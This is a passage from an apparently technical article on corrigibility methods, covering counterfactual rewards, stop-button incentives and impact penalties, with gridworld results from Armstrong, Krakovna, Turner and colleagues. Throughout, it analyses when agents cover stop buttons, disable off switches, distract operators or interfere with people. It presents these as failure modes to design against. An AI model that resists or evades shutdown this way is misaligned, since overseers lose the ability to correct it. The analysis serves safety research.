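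Armstrong and O'Rourke's default policy is to check every ID. Under that policy every adult gets a wristband and no minor does, so Y is the event that the person is an adult. The robot now earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whether or not the person has a wristband. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

The default only has to produce the right answer in the reference world, so it need not be a good policy to follow. Here the default is to check every ID, which would score −1 per person. The robot never does this, because a check would raise its expected reward at the bar by only about 1/3. The robot is still no better at judging ages than before, and about a third of the people it serves are minors who look like adults.

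The policy counterfactual also avoids the problem with the coin and the arm, in which an agent under utility indifference pressed its own button whenever it was unlucky. *Simplified explanation of stratification*, which describes an earlier version of the method, gives the example of an AI whose goal depends on what is written on a piece of paper. The AI buys a lottery ticket and plans to write one goal if it wins and another if it loses. This gains it nothing, because its reward depends on what would have been written on the paper if the AI had done nothing.

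### The parent-advice gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld version of the robot and parents example. The father is one square west of the robot and the mother two squares east. Money directly to the north gives a reward of 10 if the robot should be a banker, and a stethoscope directly to the south gives 1 if it should be a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and stays evenly split between the two reward functions if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received under the default policy "east, east, east", which leads straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents 1,000 times in each setting and scored them with the mother's answer as the correct one.

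| What the parents say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, both agents know what the parents would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the standard agent has to walk to the mother first, because her answer counts only once the agent has heard it. In the second, the standard agent avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor. It stays uncertain and takes the money, which it values at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Under the correct reward function, its reward is -0.1. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and expects an average reward of 5.2. But the mother disagrees half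 the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object.

The mother's answer is correct only because the default leads to her. If the default were "west, west, west", the father's answer would be correct. In the third setting, the standard agent would then score 5.2, and the agent that follows the mother would score 2.25. Because the experiment scores the agents by the default the designers chose, the difference between 5.0 and 2.45 mostly measures whether an agent asks the parent the designers had in mind.

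The other results depend less on the default policy. When both parents say "doctor", any default that leads to a parent gives the same correct answer, and the standard agent still avoids hearing it. In the first setting, the standard agent's detour to the mother lowers its reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

### The stop button under different defaults

In the stop-button example, let X be the event that the operator presses the button. If the operator would have pressed it under the default policy, the agent gets a reward of 10 for stopping; otherwise, it gets 10 for finishing the job. Covering the button still reduces the reward by 1, and an agent that never starts the job gets nothing. Suppose any fault is present from the start, and the default policy covers the button with probability b and otherwise works with it uncovered.

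In the half of jobs without a fault, the operator has no reason to press the button under any default, so the agent earns 10 for finishing whether it works openly or covers the button. In the half with a fault, the operator would have pressed the button with probability 1 − b. If the agent works openly, the operator stops it, and this pays 10 with probability 1 − b. If it covers the button, it finishes the job, and this pays 10 with probability b. The two actions are therefore worth:

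- Work openly: 5 + 5(1 − b) = 10 − 5b
- Cover the button, then work: 5 + 5b − 1 = 4 + 5b

The values are equal when b = 0.6. If the default covers the button more often than that, the agent covers it too.

If the default policy is to idle, the operator has nothing to stop and so never presses the button in the reference world. Idling therefore has the same effect as covering the button every time.

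| Default policy | Effective b | Work openly | Cover the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work openly | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Work openly or cover, at random | 1/2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Any of the three actions, at random | 2/3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Always cover | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 9 |

With an idle default, the agent has exactly the same incentives as the plain maximiser, so the default gives no protection here, even though doing nothing looks like the most cautious reference. Whether a random default works depends on which actions it includes. Choosing at random between working openly and covering the button works, but adding idleness as a third option makes the agent favour covering.

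The best default is to always work openly, and it protects the button better than compensating the agent for a shutdown does. Under this default, working openly at normal speed is worth 10 to the agent. Covering the button would be worth only 5 even if it carried no penalty, so the agent would still leave the button alone. The agent would also have little reason to use the fast method, which is worth 12 but causes a fault 99 times in 100. The default would have led to a press in only half of all jobs, and in the other half the agent gets nothing when the operator stops it, so the fast method is worth only about 5. But to get these results, the designers had to write a default that leaves the button uncovered, which is the behaviour they wanted from the agent in the first place.

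### Choosing the default and the model

The two natural candidates for a default policy are doing nothing and acting only to learn what people want. Doing nothing works for the envelope because someone would write in it whether or not the agent was running. It fails for the stop button because the operator presses the button only in response to something the agent does.

Checking every ID is an example of a learning policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another, in a gridworld where a user wants diamonds but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. The user corrects this if the agent visits, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. A standard agent sets them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. If the default policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user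 would have changed the reward to diamonds, so it collects only diamonds.

A learning policy with no limits could be horrific. *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes a default policy of taking people apart to see what they prefer. If those people would clearly object, the agent would leave them intact and try to work out what it would have learned by taking them apart. The agent would then behave less dangerously than its default policy, but its reward would still depend on what people would reveal while being taken apart, which may be a poor guide to what they want.

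Even with a harmless default, the agent has a reason to seek information about the reference world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* warns that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Interrogation could not change the right answer, but it might help the agent find that answer sooner.

According to the same paper, the agent can learn to estimate how people would respond under the default if the relevant causes are stable and learnable and work the same way in the actual and reference worlds. The designers then have to decide what the two worlds share. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the definition of Y depends on the model, but the method also works with other models that are equivalent for the agent. Y stays unriggable in such models, but the agent's behaviour can change.

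In the stop-button example, the calculation above assumed that any fault is there from the start, so a job with a fault in the actual world also has one in the reference world. Suppose instead that faults arise by chance during the job. The agent would observe faults and presses just as often as before, so it could not tell the two models apart. But the starting state now contains no information about the fault, so the probability that the operator would have pressed the button is (1 − b)/2 for every job, even one that turns out to be faulty. Working openly is then worth 5 for any value of b, while covering the button is still worth 4 + 5b, so the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Choosing at random between working openly and covering is no longer a safe default, and even if the default is always to work openly, the agent leaves the button uncovered only because of the cost of the cover.

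### The lack of live control

The main objection to the policy counterfactual is that people lose control over the agent in the actual world. An instruction they actually give matters only as evidence of what they would have said under the default. If the agent already knows what they would have said, it has no reason to listen. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this and say the method is not useful if people want X to give them actual control.

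Using a fixed default policy is a problem when people want to correct something the agent itself has caused. Suppose the default is to work openly, but the agent takes a different route through the workshop and a visitor is in the way. The operator reaches for the shutdown button, and the agent has time to cover it. The agent knows the operator would not have pressed the button under the default, so it earns nothing if it stops and 9 if it covers the button and finishes the job. Under a version of the shutdown problem like Thorstad's, which concerns the requests people actually make, this would be a failure.

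The policy counterfactual ignores any change of mind that the AI's actions cause, whether the AI manipulated people or they saw it behave badly. This is hard to fix without letting manipulation back in, because, as *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests, a diagram of causes and effects probably can't distinguish the two cases. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance. Hudson's transformation avoids this difficulty because it keeps a live channel for updates.

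One possible remedy is to move the branching point from the start to the present. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes agents that plan as though some sensitive part of the world, such as a person's opinions, will develop independently of the agents' actions. One way to predict how it will develop is to assume that a default policy takes over from the current state. Another is to assume that it stays as it is now.

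Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the second option with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An agent that plans as though the person will stay put takes the long way, since pushing appears to gain it nothing. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. An agent that treated instructions like this would follow those already given but have no reason to influence the next one. But it would also benefit from its own accidents. When 10% of the ice cream agent's actions were made random, it sometimes pushed the person in by chance and then took the short way.

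*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes letting people switch off the policy counterfactual. The agent would plan as though its learning process would never change, so it would have no reason to resist a change to that process. If the counterfactual started to cause problems, the user could replace it with a process that always adopts the current reward function.

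### The causal counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own solution is the causal counterfactual, which ties the reward to rare events that the agent cannot influence. In place of the single event Y, the designers choose two auxiliary events, Y<sub>yes</sub> and Y<sub>no</sub>, and pay the agent only when one of them happens:

R = I<sub>Y<sub>yes</sub></sub> · R<sub>yes</sub> + I<sub>Y<sub>no</sub></sub> · R<sub>no</sub>

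The events have to meet four conditions:

1. Both are unriggable.
2. Y<sub>yes</sub> is never more likely than X, and Y<sub>no</sub> is never more likely than the absence of X, whatever policy the agent follows.
3. Y<sub>yes</sub> is statistically independent of R<sub>yes</sub>, and Y<sub>no</sub> of R<sub>no</sub>.
4. The agent can never rule out both events.

The second condition lets people control the agent while it is running. Once X is certain, Y<sub>no</sub> is impossible, so the agent can only earn R<sub>yes</sub> and acts to maximise it. Once X is impossible, the agent maximises R<sub>no</sub> for the same reason.

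At the concert, the rare event is a human checking someone's ID. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving an adult whom a human has checked, loses 1 for serving a minor whom a human has checked, and earns nothing for serving anyone else. Suppose someone looks like an adult, which makes the probability that they are one 2/3. The probability that they are an adult and a human checks them is 1/150. In that case they end up with a wristband whatever the robot did at the door, so its expected reward at the bar is 1/150 either way. The expected penalty for a correction is 1/300 if the robot gives them a wristband and 2/300 if it refuses, so it gives them one. At the bar, it serves them if they still have the wristband, because a human who checked a minor would have taken it away.

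For the stop button, the designers could install a device that sends a stop signal in a random 1% of jobs and blocks the signal in another 1%. The agent gets a reward of 10 for stopping in the first group, 10 for finishing in the second, and nothing otherwise. The signal has to be a request that the agent carries out itself, because a press that cut the power would also determine the reward, which would violate the third condition. When the operator presses the button because of the visitor, the agent can't tell the press from a signal sent by the device, so it stops.

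This restores live control, but the agent has less reason to leave the button uncovered than it had under the policy counterfactual. Covering the button makes no difference in the rewarded jobs, since the device has to work whatever the agent does. If the designers scale up the rewards to make up for their rarity, working openly is worth 10 and covering the button is worth 9, the same as under utility indifference. If covering the button took no resources, the agent would again be indifferent. The designers also need a stop signal that works in 1% of jobs and that the agent cannot block there, before they can rely on the button in the rest.

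Another difficulty is deciding how rare the event should be. Stuart Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) proposed an early version in which a press changes the agent's goal unless a very unlikely chance event occurs. The reference world is the one in which that event does occur. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the agent's behaviour would then depend heavily on what people do in extremely improbable cases. If a button that works 99.9999% of the time failed, he argued, they would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. He added that assuming something very unlikely can lead an agent to strange beliefs about the world, but saw less of a problem with reasonably likely events. A 1% check is much safer in this respect, although the humans then have to check more people.

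Nate Soares raises a related objection to a later proposal for a counterfactual stop button. He argues that if the scheme has to handle more than a single button, the number of counterfactuals to cover grows exponentially, and most of them are so unlike reality that the situations the agent actually faces would have almost no weight in its goal. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* concedes that this is a strong challenge to using the approach for anything beyond a stop button.

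## Comparing with an agent that never acted

A default policy of doing nothing could not protect the stop button under the policy counterfactual, because nobody would press the button on an idle agent. Impact penalties also use a world in which the agent does nothing, but they penalize the agent for each difference between that world and the actual one. The hope is that an agent with little effect on the world can't do much harm even if its goal is flawed, and that it will leave its stop button alone along with everything else.

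### The form of an impact penalty

An impact penalty changes what the agent maximises to

reward − λ · d(actual state, reference state)

Here d measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to reduce that distance. Krakovna and colleagues apply the penalty at every time step. They want λ large enough to stop a robot from walking through a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A rule against all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette even if people wanted it.

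Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early version of this formula. They capped the reward but not the penalty, so that an enormous gain can't justify an enormous impact. To measure distance, they suggested choosing millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI could hardly take over the world without affecting some of these variables, even though no single one matters much.

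*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same form, subtracting a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome of each decision. It defines the harm rate relative to a reference action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature uses the reference to measure impact, not to set a standard of performance.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the reference state and the distance measure as separate choices, since each can create bad incentives of its own.

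### Relative reachability

One simple distance measure is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the reference state. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>N</sup>]

where the maximum is over all policies π and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ below 1, a state that takes longer to reach has a lower reachability. With γ equal to 1, reachability is just the probability that the agent can ever get there. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ the reference state. Its weakness is that any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another hundred.

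Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, which covers every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ<sub>x</sub> max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states in it. For each state x, the formula calculates how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the reference state, then averages these losses.

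Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Take γ = 1 and let the reference be the state with both intact, from which the agent can reach all four. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the distance is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the distance is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in either case. If the reference state has only the second vase broken and the agent has broken only the first, the distance is 1/4, even though each state has one broken vase.

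This formula penalizes the agent only for losing options, while using the absolute difference would also penalize it for gaining them. A related measure, attainable utility, replaces the states with a set of goals and compares how well the agent could achieve each.

### Interference and the starting state

The agent's starting state is the easiest reference to compute. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a fixed reference doesn't account for those changes. If someone eats a meal, every state that contains the meal becomes unreachable, and the agent receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the food itself. When an event would add δ to the distance, preventing it lowers the agent's penalty by λδ at every later step. The agent therefore has an incentive for interference, which means stopping events it did not cause in order to stay close to the reference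 state.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. Scores ran from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty that used the starting state as reference scored 0, because they took the sushi off the belt. The researchers had picked the best of eight weights λ between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failure.

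The unreachability penalty did not cause interference, but only because of a quirk of this gridworld. The agent can't restore the starting state even if it saves the sushi, so the penalty is always 1 and has no effect on its choices.

Interference could be far more serious outside a restaurant. Krakovna warned on the podcast AXRP that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

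### Doing nothing from the start

The remedy is to let the reference world change too, so that at time t it is in the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The person now eats the sushi in both worlds, so the distance is zero and the agent has no reason to intervene. With this reference, every penalty in the sushi gridworld came close to the best possible score.

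Armstrong and Levinstein took doing nothing to mean that the AI was never switched on. In their design, the signal that activates the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, and the reference world is the one where the signal didn't arrive, so the reference is an event with a definite probability. But they acknowledge in a footnote that if the AI failed to start, people would probably just try again, so the reference world might contain an active AI a few minutes later. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. This is meant to ensure that the two worlds differ only because of the AI's decisions, not because people know it is running.

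Krakovna and colleagues instead use an idle agent, which is easy to simulate in a gridworld. However, people may wait for an idle machine to do work they would have done themselves if the machine had never existed.

Neither reference has to be safe. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses the reference policy to filter out bad outcomes that the agent did not cause, and leaves the choice of policy to future work. Staying close to the reference world is therefore only as good as that world. For example, if an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, a low-impact agent has a reason not to deflect it, because doing so would move the world away from the reference.

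Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way around this with two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each compute one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at the asteroid. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses without Bob's coordinate, so giving the correct answer has little impact. Bob likewise cares only about worlds in which Alice is off, and together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running, because that AI would then be acting on an assumption it knows to be false.

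### Offsetting

Once the agent has changed something, it incurs a penalty at every step until the world matches the idle world again. Suppose a task earns a single reward and creates a distance of δ from the idle world. After collecting the reward, the agent loses λδ at every remaining step, so it gains by undoing its own work, which is called offsetting.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. If the agent stays idle, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. An agent without a penalty saved the vase and scored 0.98. An agent with discounted relative reachability and the idle reference took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back, for a score of 0. The discount matters because an agent that has saved the vase can still reach the broken-vase states, but needs a few more steps,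 which discounting counts as a loss of reachability. With γ = 1 and a penalty only for lost reachability, saving the vase incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset.

Two further tests examined other failures. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the other, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. The results with the idle reference were as follows:

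| Distance measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, γ = 1 | Leaves it | Saves it | Stuck in corner | Leaves it on |
| Unreachability, γ below 1 | Leaves it | Puts it back | Stuck in corner | Leaves it on |
| Relative reachability, losses only, γ = 1 | Leaves it | Saves it | Recoverable | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, losses only, γ below 1 | Leaves it | Puts it back | Recoverable | Disables it |
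| Relative reachability, any change | Leaves it | Puts it back | Recoverable | Leaves it on |

Every version fails at least one test. The failure on the off-switch test is the most important here, and the max(…, 0) in the formula probably explains it. In the idle world the switch ends the episode, so the idle agent has few options left. An agent that disables the switch has more options, so a measure that penalises only losses doesn't penalise it. Penalising gains as well stops the agent from disabling the switch, but makes it put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can also prevent the agent from making changes people want.

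Krakovna has since come to think that offsetting is sometimes desirable. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna cites a test case devised by the host, Daniel Filan, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and causes pollution in the process. People would want the agent to clean up the pollution but leave the plant standing. Krakovna suggests that the reward function could encode this distinction. If the agent received a reward for every step in which the vase was intact, and not just once for saving it, it would lose the later rewards by putting the vase back.

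Filan objects that the wanted effects of a task can be very hard to list. People who recover because an AI cured their cancer go on to do many things that they don't do in the idle world. A reward would have to cover all these consequences, or the agent would keep being penalized for them. Krakovna agrees that this is difficult and has no settled answer. The problem also grows with time, because an idle world that branched off years ago may have little in common with the present. *Low impact agency* points out that reversing an old change can do severe harm when people have made decisions based on it.

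### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* derives a similar penalty from the reason people care about side effects. A broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task in the same environment. Each possible task i is to reach some goal state, and has probability F(i). If the agent would need N<sub>i</sub>(s) steps to complete it from state s, the extra reward is proportional to

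Σ<sub>i</sub> F(i) · E[γ<sup>N<sub>i</sub>(s)</sup>]

By itself, this reward causes interference. Once someone has eaten a piece of sushi, nobody can do anything else with it, so the agent gains reward by stopping people from eating it.

The reference policy removes this incentive. The agent is compared with a hypothetical second agent that has followed the reference policy for the same length of time and is now in state s′. Both then pursue the same goal, and the first agent is rewarded only once both have reached it, so the exponent N<sub>i</sub>(s) becomes max(N<sub>i</sub>(s), N<sub>i</sub>(s′)). If the sushi is gone in the world where the agent never acted, the second agent never completes a task that requires it, and the first gets no reward for that task whether it saves the sushi or not.

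The paper also defines an interference incentive, which exists if some policy earns more of the extra reward alone, without the reward for the current task, than the reference policy does. In a deterministic world, the filtered reward never creates this incentive. An agent that follows the reference policy is always in state s′, so it earns γ<sup>N<sub>i</sub>(s′)</sup> for task i. Any other policy earns γ to the power of a maximum that is at least N<sub>i</sub>(s′), so it can't earn more. In this deterministic case, the filtered reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

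In the sushi gridworld, an agent with the extra reward interfered in every episode without the filter and never with it. A version that estimated the rewards with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it. The filter made no difference to side effects in the other gridworlds. In the largest gridworld, where the agent had to collect three coins without getting three boxes stuck, the exact method ran out of memory. The neural network version caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

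### When chance events differ between the two worlds

The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of coming into the room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%.

Suppose a future task needs the vase, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the task is possible in both the actual and the idle world. The person breaks the vase with probability 0.1 unless the agent keeps them out. If the person's behaviour is drawn separately in each world, an agent that does nothing expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that keeps the person out ensures that the vase survives in the actual world, so it expects 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and gains 0.09 by interfering. If the same draw applies to both worlds, the agent expects 0.9 whether it does nothing or keeps the person out, and 0 if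 it breaks the vase. It then correctly has no incentive to interfere with the person and an incentive not to break the vase.

The agent therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on this particular occasion, rather than with a new random outcome. Programmers can arrange this in a simulation by using the same random seed in both worlds. Krakovna told AXRP that this solution isn't very satisfying, because it's unclear how it would generalize to the real world. The agent would need to know whether the person was going to come in anyway. The policy counterfactual has the same difficulty with faults that arise by chance during the job.

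### Paying to restrict itself

An impact penalty can also make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up reward now to restrict its later choices. Suppose a robot starts six steps from a lever, γ is 0.9, and the distance measure penalizes any change in how quickly the robot could reach the lever. A robot that never acted would stay six steps away. The real robot doesn't need the lever, but its route to work passes within two steps of it, where the distance measure is 0.9² − 0.9⁶, or about 0.28.

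The robot could also lock its own controls so that it can't approach the lever for the next four moves. It would then need six steps again, and the penalty at that point would disappear. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.28λ to prevent itself from doing something it never planned to do. This is a problem because the operator might ask it to pull the lever while the lock is on.

The inconsistency arises because the distance depends on what the agent can do. A penalty for broken vases alone would give the robot no reason to lock its controls. Relative reachability would also give it no reason when it penalizes only lost options, since a lock can only remove options. However, agents disabled the off switch under that same measure.

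### The stop button and the idle world

In the stop-button example, let the agent receive a penalty of λ for each difference between the actual world and the world where it is idle. Suppose first that only two features count: whether the button is usable and whether the job is finished. In the idle world, the button is usable and the job is unfinished.

If the agent works openly, it finishes the job half the time and is penalized λ for that difference. The other half of the time the operator stops it, and the world matches the one where the agent did nothing. Working openly is therefore worth 5 − λ/2. If the agent covers the button, both features differ whether or not there is a fault, so covering is worth 9 − 2λ. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent works openly if λ is between 8/3 and 10. It covers the button if λ is lower and does nothing if λ is higher.

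But the idle world also contains no button press, so if "button pressed" counts as a third feature, a correction counts as an impact. Working openly then creates one difference in every job, either a finished job or a pressed button, and is worth 5 − λ. The value of covering the button stays the same because a covered button is never pressed. If the operator also calls a mechanic after each press, the call adds another difference.

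| Features that count | Work openly | Cover the button, then work | λ for which the agent works openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button usable, job finished | 5 − λ/2 | 9 − 2λ | 8/3 to 10 |
| The same and button pressed | 5 − λ | 9 − 2λ | 4 to 5 |
| The same and mechanic called | 5 − 3λ/2 | 9 − 2λ | None |

In the last row, the agent covers the button if λ is below 4.5 and does nothing if λ is above 4.5. The more detailed distance measure has made the agent less corrigible, because most of the added detail concerns the consequences of correcting it. Adding detail about the consequences of faults makes the agent more corrigible. If the measure counts two more things damaged by a faulty job that nobody stops, covering the button is worth 9 − 3λ, and the agent works openly when λ is between about 2.7 and 3.3.

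In the off-switch gridworld, by contrast, the switch ends the episode even if the agent is idle, so the reference world includes the shutdown and disabling the switch departs from it. An idle reference is therefore better at deterring the agent from blocking a shutdown that would happen whatever it did than one that responds to its behaviour, which is the kind a stop button is for.

The example also shows why finding λ by trial is risky. Designers are usually advised to start with a very high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. With the three features in the second row, a designer who lowers λ from 12 in steps of 3 gets an idle machine at 6 and a covered button at 3. A comfortable range of values worked in Krakovna and colleagues' box gridworld, but Krakovna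 says it isn't clear that this generalizes to more complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ in a related method with one that adjusts during use, with guaranteed limits on how often violations occur. Adjusting λ alone would not help in the third row, where no value works.

The choice between an idle machine and one that was never switched on also matters. Suppose the operator would wait for an idle machine, but would do the job by hand if the machine had never been switched on. With the never-switched-on reference, the job is finished in the reference world, so the agent is penalized for leaving it undone. If only the first two features count, working openly is worth 5 − λ/2, covering the button 9 − λ and doing nothing −λ. The agent now works openly at any λ above 8. If button presses count too, the value of working openly falls to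 5 − λ, and the agent covers the button at every λ.

Designers could exempt the effects they want from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest doing this for the AI's intended output, arguing that people can describe the good they are aiming for much better than all the harm they want to avoid. If finished jobs are exempt but button presses still count, the agent works openly when λ is between 8 and 10. If presses are exempt as well, any λ above 4 is enough. But then the penalty depends only on whether the button is usable, so the scheme has become a hand-written penalty for covering the button, which the comparison was supposed to replace.

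### Whether to charge for people's reactions

A button press is a human reaction to what the agent does. If the penalty includes such reactions, the agent has a reason to prevent them, for example by covering the button. The penalty can exclude them by using a reference world in which the agent is idle but people behave as though they had watched it carry out its plan. The operator then presses the button in both worlds, so the press no longer counts as a difference.

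This opens the way to manipulation, because the agent can have an effect for free if it gets a person to bring it about. Suppose it can again distract the operator, which leaves a job worth 8.5, and that the features are again the button's condition, the finished job and what the operator does. The agent's best action depends on whether the operator's behaviour counts:

- If it counts, distraction is worth 8.5 − 2λ, which is always less than covering the button. The agent works openly when λ is between 4 and 5, as before.
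- If it doesn't count, working openly is worth 5 − λ/2 and distraction 8.5 − λ. The agent distracts the operator for any λ between 0.5 and 7, and works openly only between 7 and 10.

Penalizing an agent for people's reactions may not always lead it to interfere. Preventing people from acting freely is itself a large change from the idle world, and a good distance measure would count it. Whether this is enough to deter interference depends on how the differences add up. In the mechanic example, a single cover prevents both the press and the call, so the agent still prefers to cover the button when λ is small enough for the agent to work at all.

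A compromise would be to penalize the agent only for reactions it brought about by improper means. Someone might break a vase because the agent threatened them, or because they saw the agent move it and decided they didn't want it any more. Telling these reactions apart takes a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Krakovna told AXRP that it's probably impossible to build a useful impact measure without any knowledge of human values, though impact penalties were attractive partly because they seemed to need less of it than other methods.

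## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

Offsetting arises because the idle world branched off at the start. The stepwise inaction reference branches off at the latest step instead. The agent compares the state that followed its last action with the state that would have followed the null action, so the two worlds share everything that happened before that action.

An agent that saves the vase from the conveyor belt is penalized for the difference only once, at the same step as it collects its reward. One step later, the vase is off the belt whether the agent acts or does nothing, so leaving it there brings no penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent kept the vase off the belt and left the sushi alone under every distance measure they combined with this reference.

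### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise reference as part of attainable utility preservation (AUP). The paper treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent maximises it, and the designers notice and correct mistakes. A correction does little good if the agent has already broken the equipment that the corrected goal needs, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the right goal. Since nobody can say in advance what that goal is, AUP has the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, on the theory that this tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one too. Spilled paint, for example, is bad for every goal that involves a clean factory floor.

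The designers supply n auxiliary reward functions. For each of them, Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as it could. With ∅ for the null action, the penalty is the average change in these values:

P(s, a) = (1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

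R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / C(s)

where C(s) makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. In the experiments, C(s) is the average of Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅), so an action that destroys all of the agent's abilities costs exactly λ. Turner and colleagues write both quantities as sums, but the number of goals cancels out.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone, such as relative reachability, would not deter the agent from avoiding shutdown.

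### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Comparing single steps misses effects that take longer to appear. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that moment, so the agent is never penalized for it.

The same gap affects the off switch. Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary goal, staying on, which earns 1 per step. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, and Q<sub>i</sub> is calculated as if it will, because that is the best way to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, but the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1 before scaling.

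The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent takes only null actions. The agent runs one rollout from the state its action led to and another from the state that doing nothing would have led to, then compares them. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. In the switch example, the agent is still on in one rollout and off in the other, and the penalty is the full 250.

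Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the rollouts along their whole length, with less weight on later steps. If V<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>) is the most that goal i could yield from the state reached after k null actions, the value of a rollout is

(1 − γ) · Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> · V<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>)

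Either way, the agent needs a model of what its surroundings will do while it does nothing.

### The off-switch gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. They wanted the agent to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person pacing across its path, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, which contained no information about what the designers wanted. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld, except the agent with no penalty and the AUP agent without rollouts.

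In the off-switch gridworld, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. The best result is therefore for the agent to let itself be shut down with its task unfinished.

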